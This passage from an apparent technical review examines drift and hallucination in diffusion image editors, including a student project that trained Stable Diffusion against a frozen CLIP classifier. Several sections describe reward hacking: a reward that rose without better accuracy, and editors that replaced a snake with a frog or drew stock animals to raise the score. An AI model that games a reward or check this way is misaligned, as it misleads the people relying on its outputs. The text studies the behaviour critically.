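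But this derivation leaves out the denoiser, which removes most of the noise before the decoder runs and replaces it with new detail that the prompt can influence. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, k was 17 per cent higher with the prompts that demanded an exact copy than with the short ones (the paper's text gives the largest difference as 0.006, but its table shows 0.0116). In InstructPix2Pix, the only one of the four that learned to follow instructions, the copy prompts roughly doubled the squared error, from 0.005 to 0.011.

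The other three models learned from captions, so they presumably treat "Make no change" as a description of the picture to produce. The CLIP similarity between the prompt and SDXL's output fits this reading. It rose from 0.152 at strength 0.1 to 0.184 at strength 0.4, compared with 0.153 for the source pictures.

Four strengths are also too few to establish a quadratic law. For SDXL's LPIPS values, a straight line explains 98 per cent of the variation and the quadratic form 94. The software may also have contributed to the curvature. If it rounds down to whole denoising steps, as common libraries do, the four strengths correspond to 1, 3, 4 and 6 of the 15 steps, and the LPIPS of Stable Diffusion 1.5 rises by a nearly constant 0.03 to 0.04 per step. It is safer to conclude that drift grows with strength and that asking these models for an exact copy does not prevent it.

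### Inversion, and the denoiser's share

Inversion is meant to avoid the loss from random noise. It runs the denoising steps in reverse to compute a noisy latent from which the denoiser should be able to reconstruct the source. Ram and Elavazhagan tested two versions on 50 pictures. With DDIM inversion, the basic method, the error still followed a quadratic curve, with an R² of 0.94. Null-text inversion, which also adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt until the denoiser retraces its path more closely, lowered the constant c slightly. They report that inversion reduces drift without eliminating it, but they don't give the size of the reduction, and R² measures only how well the curve fits. *Multi-turn Consistent Image Editing* (2025) tested repeated inversion on flow-based models, a newer relative of diffusion models. It found that most methods had markedly changed the content by the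 fourth reconstruction, although its own method still gave high-quality results after ten.

A more direct test of the decoder explanation comes from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*. They split the change to a latent z under a prompt that asks for no edit into two parts:

E(D(G(z))) − z = [G(z) − z] + [E(D(G(z))) − G(z)]

Here G is the denoiser's whole pass, D the decoder and E the encoder. The first bracket is the denoiser's contribution and the second is the autoencoder's. To separate the two contributions, they ran ten rounds of editing with FLUX.2, a recent open editor, and passed the latent from one round to the next without decoding it. Averaged over their six groups of photographs and illustrations, LPIPS after ten rounds was 0.32, compared with 0.46 when the picture went through the autoencoder between rounds. About 70 per cent of the drift therefore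 remained without the autoencoder passes.

The denoiser mainly shifted coarse features such as colour, tone and layout, while the autoencoder mostly damaged fine texture. Passing images through the autoencoder sometimes kept the colours steadier. This evidence comes from repeated edits by newer models, so it doesn't directly refute the decoder explanation for a single edit by Stable Diffusion, but it makes it hard to accept that the decoder causes all the drift.

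### Repeated edits by released editors

Wang and colleagues ran the same ten-round test on two commercial editors available to them only through an online service. Average LPIPS was 0.76 for Qwen Image 2.0 and 0.62 for Seedream 4.0. Dividing these figures by ten doesn't give the drift of a single edit, because each round starts from an already damaged picture. But in two examples from *ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a single call to Qwen-Image-Edit was enough to re-render the scene outside the area that the instruction concerned.

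Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) ran the longest sequences, in *Banana100*. They asked Google's Nano Banana Pro for an exact replica of a picture, then for a replica of the replica, and so on for 100 steps. They did this five times for each of 12 starting pictures. Damage became obvious after 5 to 10 steps. In a grid of cartoon portraits with red, orange, purple and blue eyes, the orange and purple disappeared within five steps. Adding a request to remove noise didn't help. The editor's published reasoning summaries first mentioned noise in the picture after 20 to 37 steps on average, depending on the picture, and often expressed confidence in failed copies. The starting pictures were AI-generated, so camera photographs may degrade at a different rate.

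Ordinary editing produces the same kind of damage. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes a four-panel comic that Nano Banana filled in one panel at a time. By the time it had filled in the third panel, a girl's expression in the first had changed, although no instruction mentioned her. In eight-turn tests, *MTEdit* (2026) found that visual damage grew in most editors, including closed commercial ones. This can happen even when an editor makes the requested changes. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) compared its full method with a version trained without the component that preserves identity. That version still followed instructions, but over ten turns it turned a chef into what looked like a different person.

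*Agent Banana* (2026) reports that regions nobody asked to change drift towards the textures and styles the generator tends to produce, as one would expect if the denoiser fills gaps with what is common. Each version can look realistic even as successive versions move steadily away from the original.

Tang and colleagues also found that a score can improve during this process although nobody is optimising it. On BRISQUE, an automatic measure of image quality for which lower is better, one clean starting picture scored 34.1 and its badly damaged twentieth copy scored −9.8. Of 23 such measures, 21 rated later copies above the first for at least some pictures. These measures are computed from the finished picture alone, as a frozen classifier's score is. Ordinary drift might likewise raise a classifier's score after an edit, without any reward training.

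Another reason commercial editors are an imperfect baseline is that their makers may have trained them to score well on learned models of image quality or human preference. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of their drift already comes from a reward. The older Stable Diffusion models give a cleaner comparison.

### Hallucination in image restoration

Drift measures how much a picture has changed, but a restoration is supposed to change it. Telling recovered detail from invented detail is harder. In image restoration, a hallucination is plausible content that was not in the true scene. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) describes the degraded picture as y = A(x) + n, where x is the true picture, A is the degradation process and n is noise. It calls a hallucination intrinsic if applying A to the restored picture gives a different result from applying A to the true one,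 and extrinsic if the results match but the restored content is wrong.

For example, suppose a blurred photograph shows a dark smudge on a frog's back. If the editor removes the smudge, the error is intrinsic, because blurring the output will not bring the smudge back. If the frog really had a cluster of spots and the editor draws three fine stripes that blur into the same smudge, the error is extrinsic and cannot be detected from the source. Even checking for intrinsic errors requires knowing the process A, and there is no such process for a sharp photograph of a camouflaged frog.

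Researchers need labelled examples to test whether a measure detects hallucinations, but these are hard to get. When two experts marked hallucinated regions in 50 images, they agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Kim and colleagues therefore produced hallucinations on purpose. They started with a diffusion method that nudges the picture towards agreement with the degraded source at each denoising step. For intrinsic cases, they reversed the nudge inside chosen patches. For extrinsic cases, they kept the agreement with the source but pushed the patches away from the true picture in pixel values and the features of a vision network. The denoiser kept the results realistic, and the program discarded attempts that didn't meet the definition.

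They applied this to 1,450 brain scans, first degrading them to resemble the output of cheaper scanners. Each scan yielded three images (an ordinary restoration, an intrinsic case and an extrinsic case), for a total of 4,350. Inside the altered patches, the overlap between tissue regions in the output and in the true scan fell from 0.86 to 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match. Yet two experts who tried to tell the altered scans from ordinary restorations were right only 50.5 per cent of the time.

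LPIPS did no better, even with the true scan for comparison. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a hallucinated image as worse than an ordinary restoration, was 0.51 for intrinsic cases and 0.50 for extrinsic ones. LPIPS averages differences over the whole image, so a small false structure barely changes the score. Kim and colleagues' measure, SHAFE, gives most weight to the worst patches, and its AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.82 depending on the type of error and the vision network. They also hand-labelled 300 outputs of ordinary restoration networks, on which the best version of SHAFE reached 0.79 and LPIPS reached 0.42. A low LPIPS value in a drift test therefore doesn't rule out a small invented detail, such as a new eye on a frog.

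Kim and colleagues forced these errors, so their dataset doesn't measure how often editors hallucinate in normal use. *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?* (2025) gives some evidence from normal use. When Nano Banana Pro enlarged low-resolution photographs, it scored more than 4 decibels below the best specialised method on one standard test set, which means at least 2.5 times the squared error. Some outputs had textures that differed from the true picture, and others extended the scene beyond its original border. The decibel figure counts harmless shifts in position or colour along with these inventions, so it doesn't measure the rate of hallucination either.

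## Controlled experiment: camouflaged animals edited for a frozen CLIP classifier

The student project by Astrom and colleagues is the most direct test of an editor trained on a frozen classifier's score. They wanted to know whether an image generator that has learned what animals look like could reveal a hidden animal without turning it into a different one. They ran the same editor with and without the training on the same photographs, and compared both sets of edits with the unedited originals. They judged the edits by CLIP's accuracy and didn't publish a measure of how far the edits drifted from the originals, so their results are better evidence about recognition than about faithfulness to the source.

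### Photographs, editor and training

The photographs come from COD10K, a collection of pictures of animals camouflaged in natural surroundings, such as a deer standing in brush. Astrom and colleagues kept 4,000 of them for testing. Their classifier was the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, which divides each 224-by-224-pixel picture into 16-by-16-pixel patches. They chose it because its small patches made the reward more sensitive to edits of camouflaged scenes.

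The editor was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which encoded each photograph, added noise and denoised the result. Training changed only the LoRA weights in the denoiser's attention layers, which were less than 1 per cent of the denoiser's total weights. In the main runs the prompt was empty, so the editor received no labels when tested, and they affected it only through training.

Astrom and colleagues trained the editor in two ways. First, they used reinforcement learning, with the rise in the true class's logit as the reward. These runs used 256 to 1,024 training photographs, noise strengths from 0.2 to 0.4, and up to 500 epochs. Second, they backpropagated the cross-entropy loss through the whole editing loop, using the full training set, a noise strength of 0.4, and 30 epochs.

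Astrom and colleagues also released their reinforcement learning code as a software package. Its documentation appears on the *imageddpo* page of the package catalogue run by Socket, a software security company. A noise strength of 0.4 means that denoising starts at level 400 of 1,000. The documentation's example uses 50 sampling steps, so strengths of 0.2 and 0.4 leave 10 and 20 steps to run, which matches the range the researchers mention. Users supply their own prompts and reward function, so the package doesn't set a standard prompt or a weight for the LPIPS penalty that the researchers tried.

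DDPO normally compares each reward with the average for its prompt. If every photograph has the same empty prompt, this compares edits of easy photographs with edits of hard ones. According to the documentation, the package fixes this by attaching an identifier to each image so that it can compare edits of the same photograph with one another.

### Most of the loss came before the reward

The table shows the percentage of test pictures for which CLIP ranked the true class first, in its top three, and in its top five.

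| Pictures given to CLIP | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 44.57 | 68.51 | 77.00 |
| Edited, no reward training | 11.40 | 26.60 | 35.98 |
| Edited after reinforcement learning | 14.51 | 32.18 | 41.07 |
| Edited after backpropagation | 25.32 | 45.95 | 56.07 |

Editing the photographs with the untuned editor lowered CLIP's top-1 accuracy by 33.2 points. Training the editor with reinforcement learning recovered 3.1 of those points and training it with backpropagation recovered 13.9, so even with the better editor, CLIP's accuracy was still 19 points lower than on the unedited photographs. With 4,000 test pictures, the sampling error in any of the top-1 figures is about 1.6 points at most. Astrom and colleagues report no statistically significant improvement over unedited photographs, which understates a large drop in accuracy.

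The amount of noise the editor added helps explain the size of the initial loss. Under Stable Diffusion 1.5's standard schedule, a strength of 0.4 multiplies the source latent by about 0.65 and the random noise by about 0.76, so the noise is stronger than the photograph. A deer's outline against bright snow might survive this, but the faint edge between a brown frog and a brown leaf probably would not.

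Training cannot recover the evidence about the class that the noise destroys, because the program adds the noise before any trainable weight acts, and by the data processing inequality no later step can restore what was lost. Training can only teach the denoiser to use the remaining evidence better, or to draw its best guess in a form that CLIP recognises easily. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 19-point gap was recoverable, because Astrom and colleagues report no run with the noise turned off. Such a run would have measured the loss from the autoencoder alone.

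Some of the initial loss may have come from the image size used in the set-up rather than from generative editing itself. Astrom and colleagues describe 224 by 224 pixels as the usual input size for Stable Diffusion, but that is CLIP's input size, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on 512 by 512 images. If they ran the editor at the smaller size, each photograph became a latent of only 28 by 28 cells, and an animal 40 pixels long spanned only five cells.

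Even after backpropagation, the true class dropped out of CLIP's top five for a further 21 per cent of the pictures, slightly more than the fall in top-1 accuracy. If the edits had only made similar animals, such as frogs and toads, harder to tell apart, the true class should usually have stayed in the top five. In many pictures, the editor evidently removed most of what identified the true animal. The figures don't show in which pictures it drew another animal and in which it left only a mess.

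If anything, the comparison with unedited photographs gave the editor an advantage, because the editor had learned from labelled COD10K photographs while CLIP used only class names. A fairer comparison would use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings with the same labels. Astrom and colleagues recommend this as a more direct method, and it would probably have widened the gap.

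Backpropagation's 11-point lead over reinforcement learning in the table cannot be attributed to the training method alone, because the two arms also differed in their objective, the number of training photographs and how the editor sampled. Cross-entropy penalises a rise in the wrong classes' logits, while the logit reward does not, and this alone might account for much of the difference. The table also includes only one untuned editor, although the reinforcement learning runs used a range of noise strengths. If the reported run added less noise than the untuned editor did, some of its 3.1-point gain came from the noise setting.

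### Prompts that describe the task

Astrom and colleagues tried to help the editor with three prompts that applied to every photograph: "De-camouflage the animal", "Increase edge sharpness and contrast" and "Enhance the visibility of the camouflaged animal". They trained a model with each prompt and tracked its loss and accuracy on validation photographs. The three prompts performed about equally well, and none was meaningfully better than the empty prompt.

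A fixed instruction such as "de-camouflage the animal" probably had no effect because it carries no information about the particular photograph, so the LoRA weights could learn whatever it might contribute without it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had also never learned to follow instructions, and the backpropagation runs used a guidance scale of 1.0, which means the software did not exaggerate the difference between the denoiser's predictions with and without the prompt. These are less likely explanations, because putting the label in the prompt had a dramatic effect.

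### The snake that became a frog

Astrom and colleagues show six edits by the editor trained with backpropagation, three they consider good and three they consider bad. In the good ones, CLIP still recognised a grasshopper, a frog and a spider. The editor had simplified the colours behind the grasshopper. It had blurred the background behind the frog and the spider, much as a photographer might with a wide aperture, and this made the animals stand out. These edits are some evidence that a label-blind editor can learn a legitimate way of raising the score, though the blurring also discards what was in the background.

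In the bad edits, CLIP classified a turtle as an owl, a snake as a frog and a spider as a moth. The editor completely replaced the snake with something resembling a frog. In the spider photograph, it seems to have generated a moth independently of the animal in the source. Both edits are content substitution, and the editor was not given the class in either case.

They attribute this to the task being circular. The editor needs the hidden animal's identity to remove the noise correctly, but the purpose of removing the noise is to identify the animal. When the picture is ambiguous, the editor picks one plausible animal and draws it in detail.

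A small calculation shows why this hurts. Suppose that the evidence left after noising makes a snake 70 per cent likely and a frog 30 per cent likely. A classifier that always picks the likelier animal is right 70 per cent of the time. An editor that draws each animal as often as it is likely to be there is right with probability

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

because it draws a snake in 70 per cent of the snake photographs and a frog in 30 per cent of the frog photographs. It also hides its own uncertainty. Given the original photograph, CLIP can rank frog first and snake second, and the right answer stays within reach. Given a crisp frog, it has no reason to rank snake anywhere near the top. That fits the heavy losses in the top-5 column.

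The explanation is plausible, but it blames camouflage too much. An editor doesn't need to be told the class when the picture contains enough evidence of it, and here the editor had destroyed some of that evidence by adding noise. A snake that is visible in the photograph may be ambiguous at a noise strength of 0.4. Astrom and colleagues remark that the animals in the bad examples were considerably harder to see, even for a person. But three chosen examples are too few to settle whether difficulty was the cause, and the team had no difficulty ratings for its photographs.

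*SeamCam* (Karimi Monsefi, Meyarian and colleagues, 2026) may provide such ratings. It proposes a score for how detectable a camouflaged animal is, and counts an animal as well camouflaged if it remains hard to find even when one knows what kind of animal to look for. Scores like these could be used to check whether the substitutions are more common among the best-hidden animals, as the circularity argument predicts. If easily visible animals changed into other animals nearly as often, the noise would be the more likely cause.

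It is also unclear what training on CLIP's score contributed to these substitutions. The untuned editor had already cut accuracy to 11 per cent, presumably by redrawing many animals as something else. Training with cross-entropy then favoured outputs that CLIP could label confidently, which may have turned vague shapes into recognisable frogs. Testing this would require the untuned editor's version of the same snake photograph, made with the same random noise.

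### A reward that kept rising

The reward rose steadily in the reinforcement learning runs, and in some it was still rising after 500 epochs. Astrom and colleagues carried out more than a hundred runs with different training sets, prompts and noise strengths, but none produced an editor that improved on the unedited photographs. They attribute this to the reward, which measured how much one logit rose, not whether CLIP answered correctly, so the logit for a wrong class could rise as much or more.

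This can easily happen with CLIP. All the class descriptions began with "An image of", and most ended with an animal's name, so their embeddings probably have much in common. An edit that turns the picture's embedding towards what they share raises every similarity. CLIP multiplies the similarities by 100, so raising them all by 0.02 would add 2 to the reward without changing the ranking of the classes.

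The untuned editor made CLIP's answers much worse, so it presumably lowered the true class's logit on most photographs, and the average reward would then have started below zero. A climb from −4 to −1 would look like steady progress on a graph, but the average edit would still lower that logit. The reported results fit this reading fairly well, since reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 3 points over the untuned editor but left it 30 points below its level with no editing.

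Overfitting is a third possible explanation. The program computed the reward on a training set of at most 1,024 photographs, and CLIP's accuracy on other photographs. Astrom and colleagues found that larger training sets gave better validation results but a slower rise in reward, as one would expect if part of the rise came from memorising individual photographs. They don't report the accuracy on the training photographs, which would show how large that part was.

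These runs count as reward hacking, but the editor did not learn the most familiar hack, which is to add invisible patterns that make CLIP name the true class. If it had, accuracy on the test photographs would have been high. The editor was label-blind and could not distinguish a snake from a frog, so it could not choose the right pattern to add. That prevented this kind of hack, but it did not stop the editor from damaging the snake in the image.

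### How much weight the project can bear

*Gaussian Glasses* was a final project for a course and was not peer-reviewed. Each trained editor's row in the table comes from a single saved model, with no indication of how much the result would vary between training runs. Astrom and colleagues used the same CLIP model for training and testing, so even the 14-point gain from backpropagation might shrink with another classifier. The six examples show that the editor sometimes replaced the animal, but it is unclear how often, because the team published no LPIPS values or human ratings of the edited pictures.

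The finding that an untuned diffusion editor damages recognition of camouflaged animals is solid enough. The effect is very large, the test set is big, and the measurement only requires running two public models in sequence. The finding that reward training can't repair the damage is weaker because it rests on one family of editors with a small LoRA adapter, and Astrom and colleagues say they did not try to maximize accuracy.

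Their runs on artificially corrupted pictures are even weaker. Noise and blur seemed to suit a diffusion model better than camouflage, and CLIP's accuracy had plenty of room to improve. On ImageNet photographs with the most severe corruption, it ranged from 8.9 per cent with impulse noise to 39.3 per cent with frost. Astrom and colleagues had time to try only two configurations. The reward rose slowly and consistently in these tests, but the outputs soon collapsed into heavily corrupted pictures that did not improve CLIP's accuracy.

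Even so, they end by warning that current generative models are ill-suited to preparing pictures for a classifier when the task requires preserving meaning exactly under ambiguity. They include corrupted pictures in their negative result. Other researchers have since published results that bear on this claim.

### Restoration methods that did improve recognition

Task-driven restoration trains an image restorer to help a recognition system as well as, or instead of, a human viewer. *UniRestore* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built such a restorer on Stable Diffusion, using 80,000 ImageNet photographs artificially damaged in 15 ways, including blur, noise and bad weather. In one stage, the model learned to recover the features of the clean photograph from the damaged one. In the next, an adapter in the decoder was trained using cross-entropy from a ResNet-50 classifier for the classification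 task. The restorer received no label in use.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *TaskTok*, used a different kind of model, which compresses a picture into a short sequence of numerical tokens and rebuilds it from them. Their restorer learns which tokens matter for a task and repairs only those. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Noise-Free One-Step LoRA for Task-Driven Image Restoration with Diffusion Priors*, used Stable Diffusion with LoRA weights, much as Astrom and colleagues did, but replaced the repeated denoising with a single pass and added no noise. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent.

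| Restorer | Classifier | Classifier frozen? | Damaged | Restored | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | apparently | 51.75 | 71.65 | 72.80 |
| Chen and colleagues | ViT-B | apparently | 67.65 | 77.05 | 78.70 |
| Lee and colleagues | ResNet | no, retrained on restored pictures | 42.9 | 56.2 | 66.2 |
| Lee and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | apparently | 38.7 | 58.4 | – |
| Lee and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B | apparently | 46.1 | 66.5 | – |
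| Kim and Lee | ResNet | no, trained alongside the restorer | 46.0 | 69.3 | 82.5 |

"Apparently" means that the researchers took a classifier trained on clean photographs and describe no further training of it. Those are the relevant rows for someone who can't change the classifier. Kim and Lee's 23-point gain, on photographs of 200 bird species, combines the effects of better pictures and of a classifier that had adapted to them. Their figure of 46.0 also comes from a network trained on damaged pictures rather than a frozen one.

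Chen and colleagues' result with ResNet-50 comes closest to a refutation. Their restorer, built on the same family of generators as the camouflage editor, recovered 95 per cent of the accuracy lost to the damage, with a classifier that seems to have stayed fixed. They damaged their pictures with the same published procedure used to make the corrupted ImageNet pictures that Astrom and colleagues had tried. The negative result on corrupted pictures therefore seems to be due to two unfinished runs rather than a property of generative models.

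The improvement also carried over to classifiers that were not used to train the restorer: ViT-B in Chen and colleagues' test, and both ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B in Lee and colleagues'. This is evidence that the restorers did more than add patterns to which one classifier responds. It is weaker evidence against content substitution, since any classifier would recognise a typical picture of the right animal. Lee and colleagues' harsher test gives some reason for caution. The restored pictures were much closer to the clean ones by LPIPS than the damaged pictures were (0.23 against 0.64), but their peak signal-to-noise ratio was lower (20.45 decibels against 21.79), which corresponds to about a third more squared error per pixel. The restorer made the pictures easier to recognise and perceptually closer to the clean ones, but some of the detail it drew was misplaced or wrong.

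Generative restorers don't always help, either. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, an earlier diffusion method called DiffBIR raised ViT-B's accuracy only from 67.65 to 68.05. When they trained it further on several tasks at once, including classification, accuracy fell to 66.85, lower than on the damaged pictures. They suggest that the method couldn't handle several objectives together.

### What the successful methods had that the camouflage editor lacked

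All three groups had a clean photograph to match every damaged one, because they had done the damage themselves. Training could therefore compare the restored picture with what the scene had really looked like. Kim and Lee's loss for the restorer shows the difference most clearly, because apart from terms for visual realism it contains no class label at all:

L(x̂, x) = ½ ( ‖H(x̂) − H(x)‖₁ + ‖H₀(x̂) − H₀(x)‖₁ )

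Here x̂ is the restored picture and x is the clean one. H gives the internal features of the classifier being trained, H₀ gives those of a fixed classifier trained on clean photographs, and the bars denote the sum of absolute differences. A stock picture of the right species might get the same label as the true photograph, but differences in posture, lighting or markings would change its features and increase the loss. The cross-entropy loss in *Gaussian Glasses* compared only the class.

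The successful methods also limited how much new content the generator could add. Chen and colleagues feed repaired features of the damaged picture directly into the decoder, so some information bypasses the denoiser. Removing the module that does this lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 71.65 to 64.25. Lee and colleagues found that repairing all 64 tokens of a picture lowered accuracy from 48.5 to 46.3, and they warn that doing so can overwrite reliable evidence and shift the picture's meaning. Their final 64-token version repaired only 12 tokens and reached 55.3, although other changes to the method contributed to that gain.

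In Kim and Lee's experiments, an earlier restorer that adds mild random noise to the damaged picture before denoising gave different results for the same blurry picture of a cat. It drew the cat's mouth and whiskers in one run and something like a dog's nose in another. This is the same behaviour that turned the snake into a frog, though the cat was not camouflaged. When Kim and Lee removed the noise from their own LoRA restorer, accuracy on the bird photographs rose from 66.9 to 69.2. But with a different adapter, which steers the denoiser from outside without changing its weights, removing the noise lowered accuracy slightly, from 67.1 to 66.7.

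A 2-point gain is too small to explain a 33-point loss, although Kim and Lee were comparing against a method that already used only mild noise. Having clean photographs probably matters more, but none of the three groups reports training its restorer without them, on the classifier's score alone. That experiment would separate the two explanations for the camouflage editor's failure, the lack of clean photographs for comparison and the excessive noise.

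The comparison is hard to supply for camouflaged animals because there is no clean original. Someone would have to decide what the clearer version looks like, perhaps with a darker leaf or a brighter frog, and each choice would make the image less accurate to the scene.

Artificial damage can also be too severe for restoration to help much. Kim and Lee tested their method on pictures of printed words. A reading system identified 95.7 per cent of the clean words correctly and 20.6 per cent of the damaged ones, and restoring the damaged words raised their score only to 25.7 per cent. A few smudged strokes may fit several letters equally well, and then a restorer can't recover the right one just from how letters usually look. Astrom and colleagues warned of a similar ambiguity, and their warning holds up better for pictures of this kind than for blur and noise in general.

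## What happens when the editor is told the label

Astrom and colleagues also ran tests, called ORACLE, in which they gave their editor the correct label. The prompt was "A clear photo of" followed by the name of the animal. CLIP's accuracy on the edited test pictures was close to 100 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the best editor without the label and 45 per cent for the unedited photographs. But the edited pictures no longer resembled the originals. The team shows three of them, a cat, a frog and a mantis, and remarks that the model tends to cheat.

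### An upper bound that bounds very little

Astrom and colleagues attributed the label-blind editor's failures to a circular task, in which the editor has to know the animal in order to reveal it. The ORACLE prompt removes this circularity by giving the editor the label. If the editor had lacked only the animal's identity, it should then have made the real frog visible among the leaves, but it drew a different frog. With 64 equally common classes, a class name would carry only 6 bits of information, and the name doesn't specify where the frog sits or which way it faces. The editor would have to get those details from the photograph, and the cross-entropy loss doesn't reward it for doing so.

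How much of the rise in accuracy came from the reward is unclear, because Astrom and colleagues report no run of the untuned editor with the ORACLE prompt. Stable Diffusion draws a frog when the prompt asks for one, so part of the rise probably needed no reward training. In that case, the training may have taught the editor to follow the prompt over the photograph wherever the two conflicted.

The paper describes ORACLE as an upper bound. This is correct, but only because no editor can exceed 100 per cent, so the experiment wasn't needed to show it. A more useful bound would be the highest accuracy CLIP could reach if the editor brought out only what the photographs contain. Suppose the evidence left after noising is enough to identify 60 per cent of the animals. An editor that follows a prompt containing the label scores about 100 per cent. It would score the same if the evidence were enough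 for only 10 per cent, or if every photograph were replaced with a grey square. The experiment therefore can't measure what is recoverable from the photographs, which is what limits an editor without the label.

When given the label, a denoiser with a small set of LoRA weights produced pictures that CLIP recognised almost every time. The label-blind editor's 25 per cent accuracy is therefore unlikely to come from an inability to draw recognisable animals.

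### What a single photograph can test

The team also trained the editor by reinforcement learning on a single photograph of a batfish. It quickly settled on what they call the prototypical "batfish", though they doubt that the creature in the picture is really a batfish. One of their published reward curves comes from a run of this kind, with one photograph and an ORACLE prompt, which they used to confirm that the training code worked.

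Testing the easiest case is a sensible check, because if the reward does not rise even there, something is broken. For example, the update may have the wrong sign, or the program may be scoring the wrong class. The reward rose more slowly when Astrom and colleagues moved to a larger set of photographs and then removed the text as well.

The check cannot detect an error that keeps the source image from reaching the editor. If the program mistakenly fed the denoiser pure noise instead of the noised photograph, the editor could still learn to draw a batfish, and the reward curve would look just as good. To catch this error, one could turn the noise down, reward the editor for returning the source image, and see whether it can.

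A single photograph's label also stays the same throughout training, so the LoRA weights can store it. The editor would probably have produced much the same batfish with an empty prompt.

### Labels in the loss and labels in use

All of the team's training used labels, either in the cross-entropy loss or in the reward, but an editor is label-informed only if it also receives the labels of new photographs. Training with labels teaches an editor what frogs look like in general. The ORACLE editor is also told that the photograph it is editing shows a frog.

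The distinction does not hold if the test photographs were also in the training set, because the editor may have memorised each one's label. The batfish run is the extreme case. A label-blind test therefore needs an empty or fixed prompt and photographs that the editor has never seen.

Outside an experiment, nobody has the correct label to put in the prompt, or they wouldn't need a classifier. They could use the classifier's own guess instead, and CLIP's first guess is right for 45 per cent of the unedited camouflage photographs. If the editor followed its prompt as reliably as in the ORACLE runs, CLIP would give each edited picture the same label it gave the original. Its accuracy would stay near 45 per cent, but it would assign high confidence to nearly every answer.

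### Other routes for the label

An editor given an empty prompt can still receive the label, because some generators take the class as a separate numerical input. *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) compares its method with one of these, called BIN, which changes a face so that a classifier gives a different answer. BIN's encoder consists of the frozen classifier's convolutional layers. Its decoder rebuilds the picture using connections that carry detail from the encoder. The target class acts on those connections as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the class.

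The label can also arrive as a learned embedding. Chang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Classifier-Guided Semantic Optimization*, leave Stable Diffusion and the classifier unchanged and train only a list of numbers, e_a, that takes the place of the prompt for class a. They choose it to minimise

E[ℓ(F(G(x, e_a)), a)]

where G is the editor, F the frozen classifier and ℓ the classification loss. Training takes 100 to 200 pictures. Afterwards, the user picks the embedding for "cat" or "mustache" and so supplies the label, although no word of it appears anywhere.

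A classifier's last layer compares a picture's features with a weight vector for each class. In a sufficiently large and well-trained network, each vector points in the same direction as the average features of its class, measured from the average over all classes. Chang and colleagues prove that optimising the embeddings against the frozen classifier aligns the average features of the edited pictures with their class's weight vector. The classifier's average features for cats therefore determine the best "cat" embedding. This is a formal reason to expect edits to produce typical members of the class, although the result concerns averages and idealised training, and individual edits may differ. To preserve everything else in the picture, Chang and colleagues had to add a second loss that compares the edited latent with the source.

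An editor can also receive the label through a classifier's gradient. *End to End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) presents DOODL, a method that adjusts a single picture's latent to raise a pre-trained classifier's score. One use is to make Stable Diffusion draw fine-grained categories outside its vocabulary, using a classifier that distinguishes them. The user specifies the class by choosing which score to raise. If that choice is based on a test photograph's true label, the method receives as much information about the label as an ORACLE prompt provides.

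Selection is the least obvious way for the label to affect the result. Suppose CLIP classifies a label-blind editor's output as a frog 30 per cent of the time when the editor is given a murky frog photograph. The researcher makes ten independent edits of each photograph and keeps the one with the highest logit for the true class. The chance that CLIP classifies at least one of the ten as a frog is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. The editor never receives the label, but the reported accuracy depends on it. Choosing the noise strength for each test photograph by its true-class score would have a similar effect.

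### The age input and the eyeglasses

Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, anticipated what an optimiser does when one of its inputs is the answer. They wanted to find out what a classifier relied on when it judged whether a celebrity's face was young or old. The classifier was right about 91 per cent of the time. To edit the faces they used AttGAN, a generator that takes a photograph and a list of attributes, such as hair colour, baldness and glasses, and redraws the face to match. For a face I and a target answer c′, they searched for the attribute list A′ that minimised

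λ · loss(C(G(I, A′)), c′) + ‖I − G(I, A′)‖₁

where C is the classifier, G is AttGAN, and the second term is the total change in pixel values. The weight λ sets how much a change of answer is worth.

One of AttGAN's inputs was young/old. Liu and colleagues expected that a search over all the attributes would simply set this input to "old". AttGAN would then add wrinkles and the classifier would label the image "old". This would reveal nothing about the classifier, so they held that input at its original value and searched over the other 12.

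With the age input fixed, all three young faces in one of Liu and colleagues' examples acquired eyeglasses when they were edited to be classified as "old". Glasses were much more common among the people labelled old in the training photographs, so the classifier had probably learned to treat them as a sign of age. This was a success for Liu and colleagues, who were looking for such biases. It would be reward hacking if the user wanted a picture of the same person at 70, since the glasses raise the score without making the face look any older. Fixing the age input removed one shortcut, but the optimiser could still use another feature correlated with the class.

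Whether setting the young/old input counts as cheating depends on whether the purpose is to explain the classifier or to age the face. If it is to age the face, the input could have produced the better picture, because the user asked for a face with added wrinkles.

*Generative Counterfactuals for Neural Networks via Attribute-Informed Perturbation* (2021) also gives its generator the label that its classifier predicts. The face generator takes 13 attributes, including "Male", and the target classifier predicts whether a face is male or female. Unless the search holds "Male" fixed, it can change the classifier's answer directly by changing that attribute.

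Liu and colleagues also ran their method without changing the class, which is closer to restoration. They started from handwritten digits and searched for versions that made the classifier more confident of the digit's own class. The handwriting became more regular and easier for people to read. This helps if the task is to read a number, but it would remove the evidence a forensic examiner needs to compare two people's sevens.

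### Stronger guidance, larger side effects

A user whose prompt has too little effect usually turns up the guidance. In classifier-free guidance, the denoiser predicts the noise twice, once with the condition c (a prompt or a list of attributes) and once with an empty condition ∅. The program then combines the two predictions:

ε = ε(∅) + ω · (ε(c) − ε(∅))

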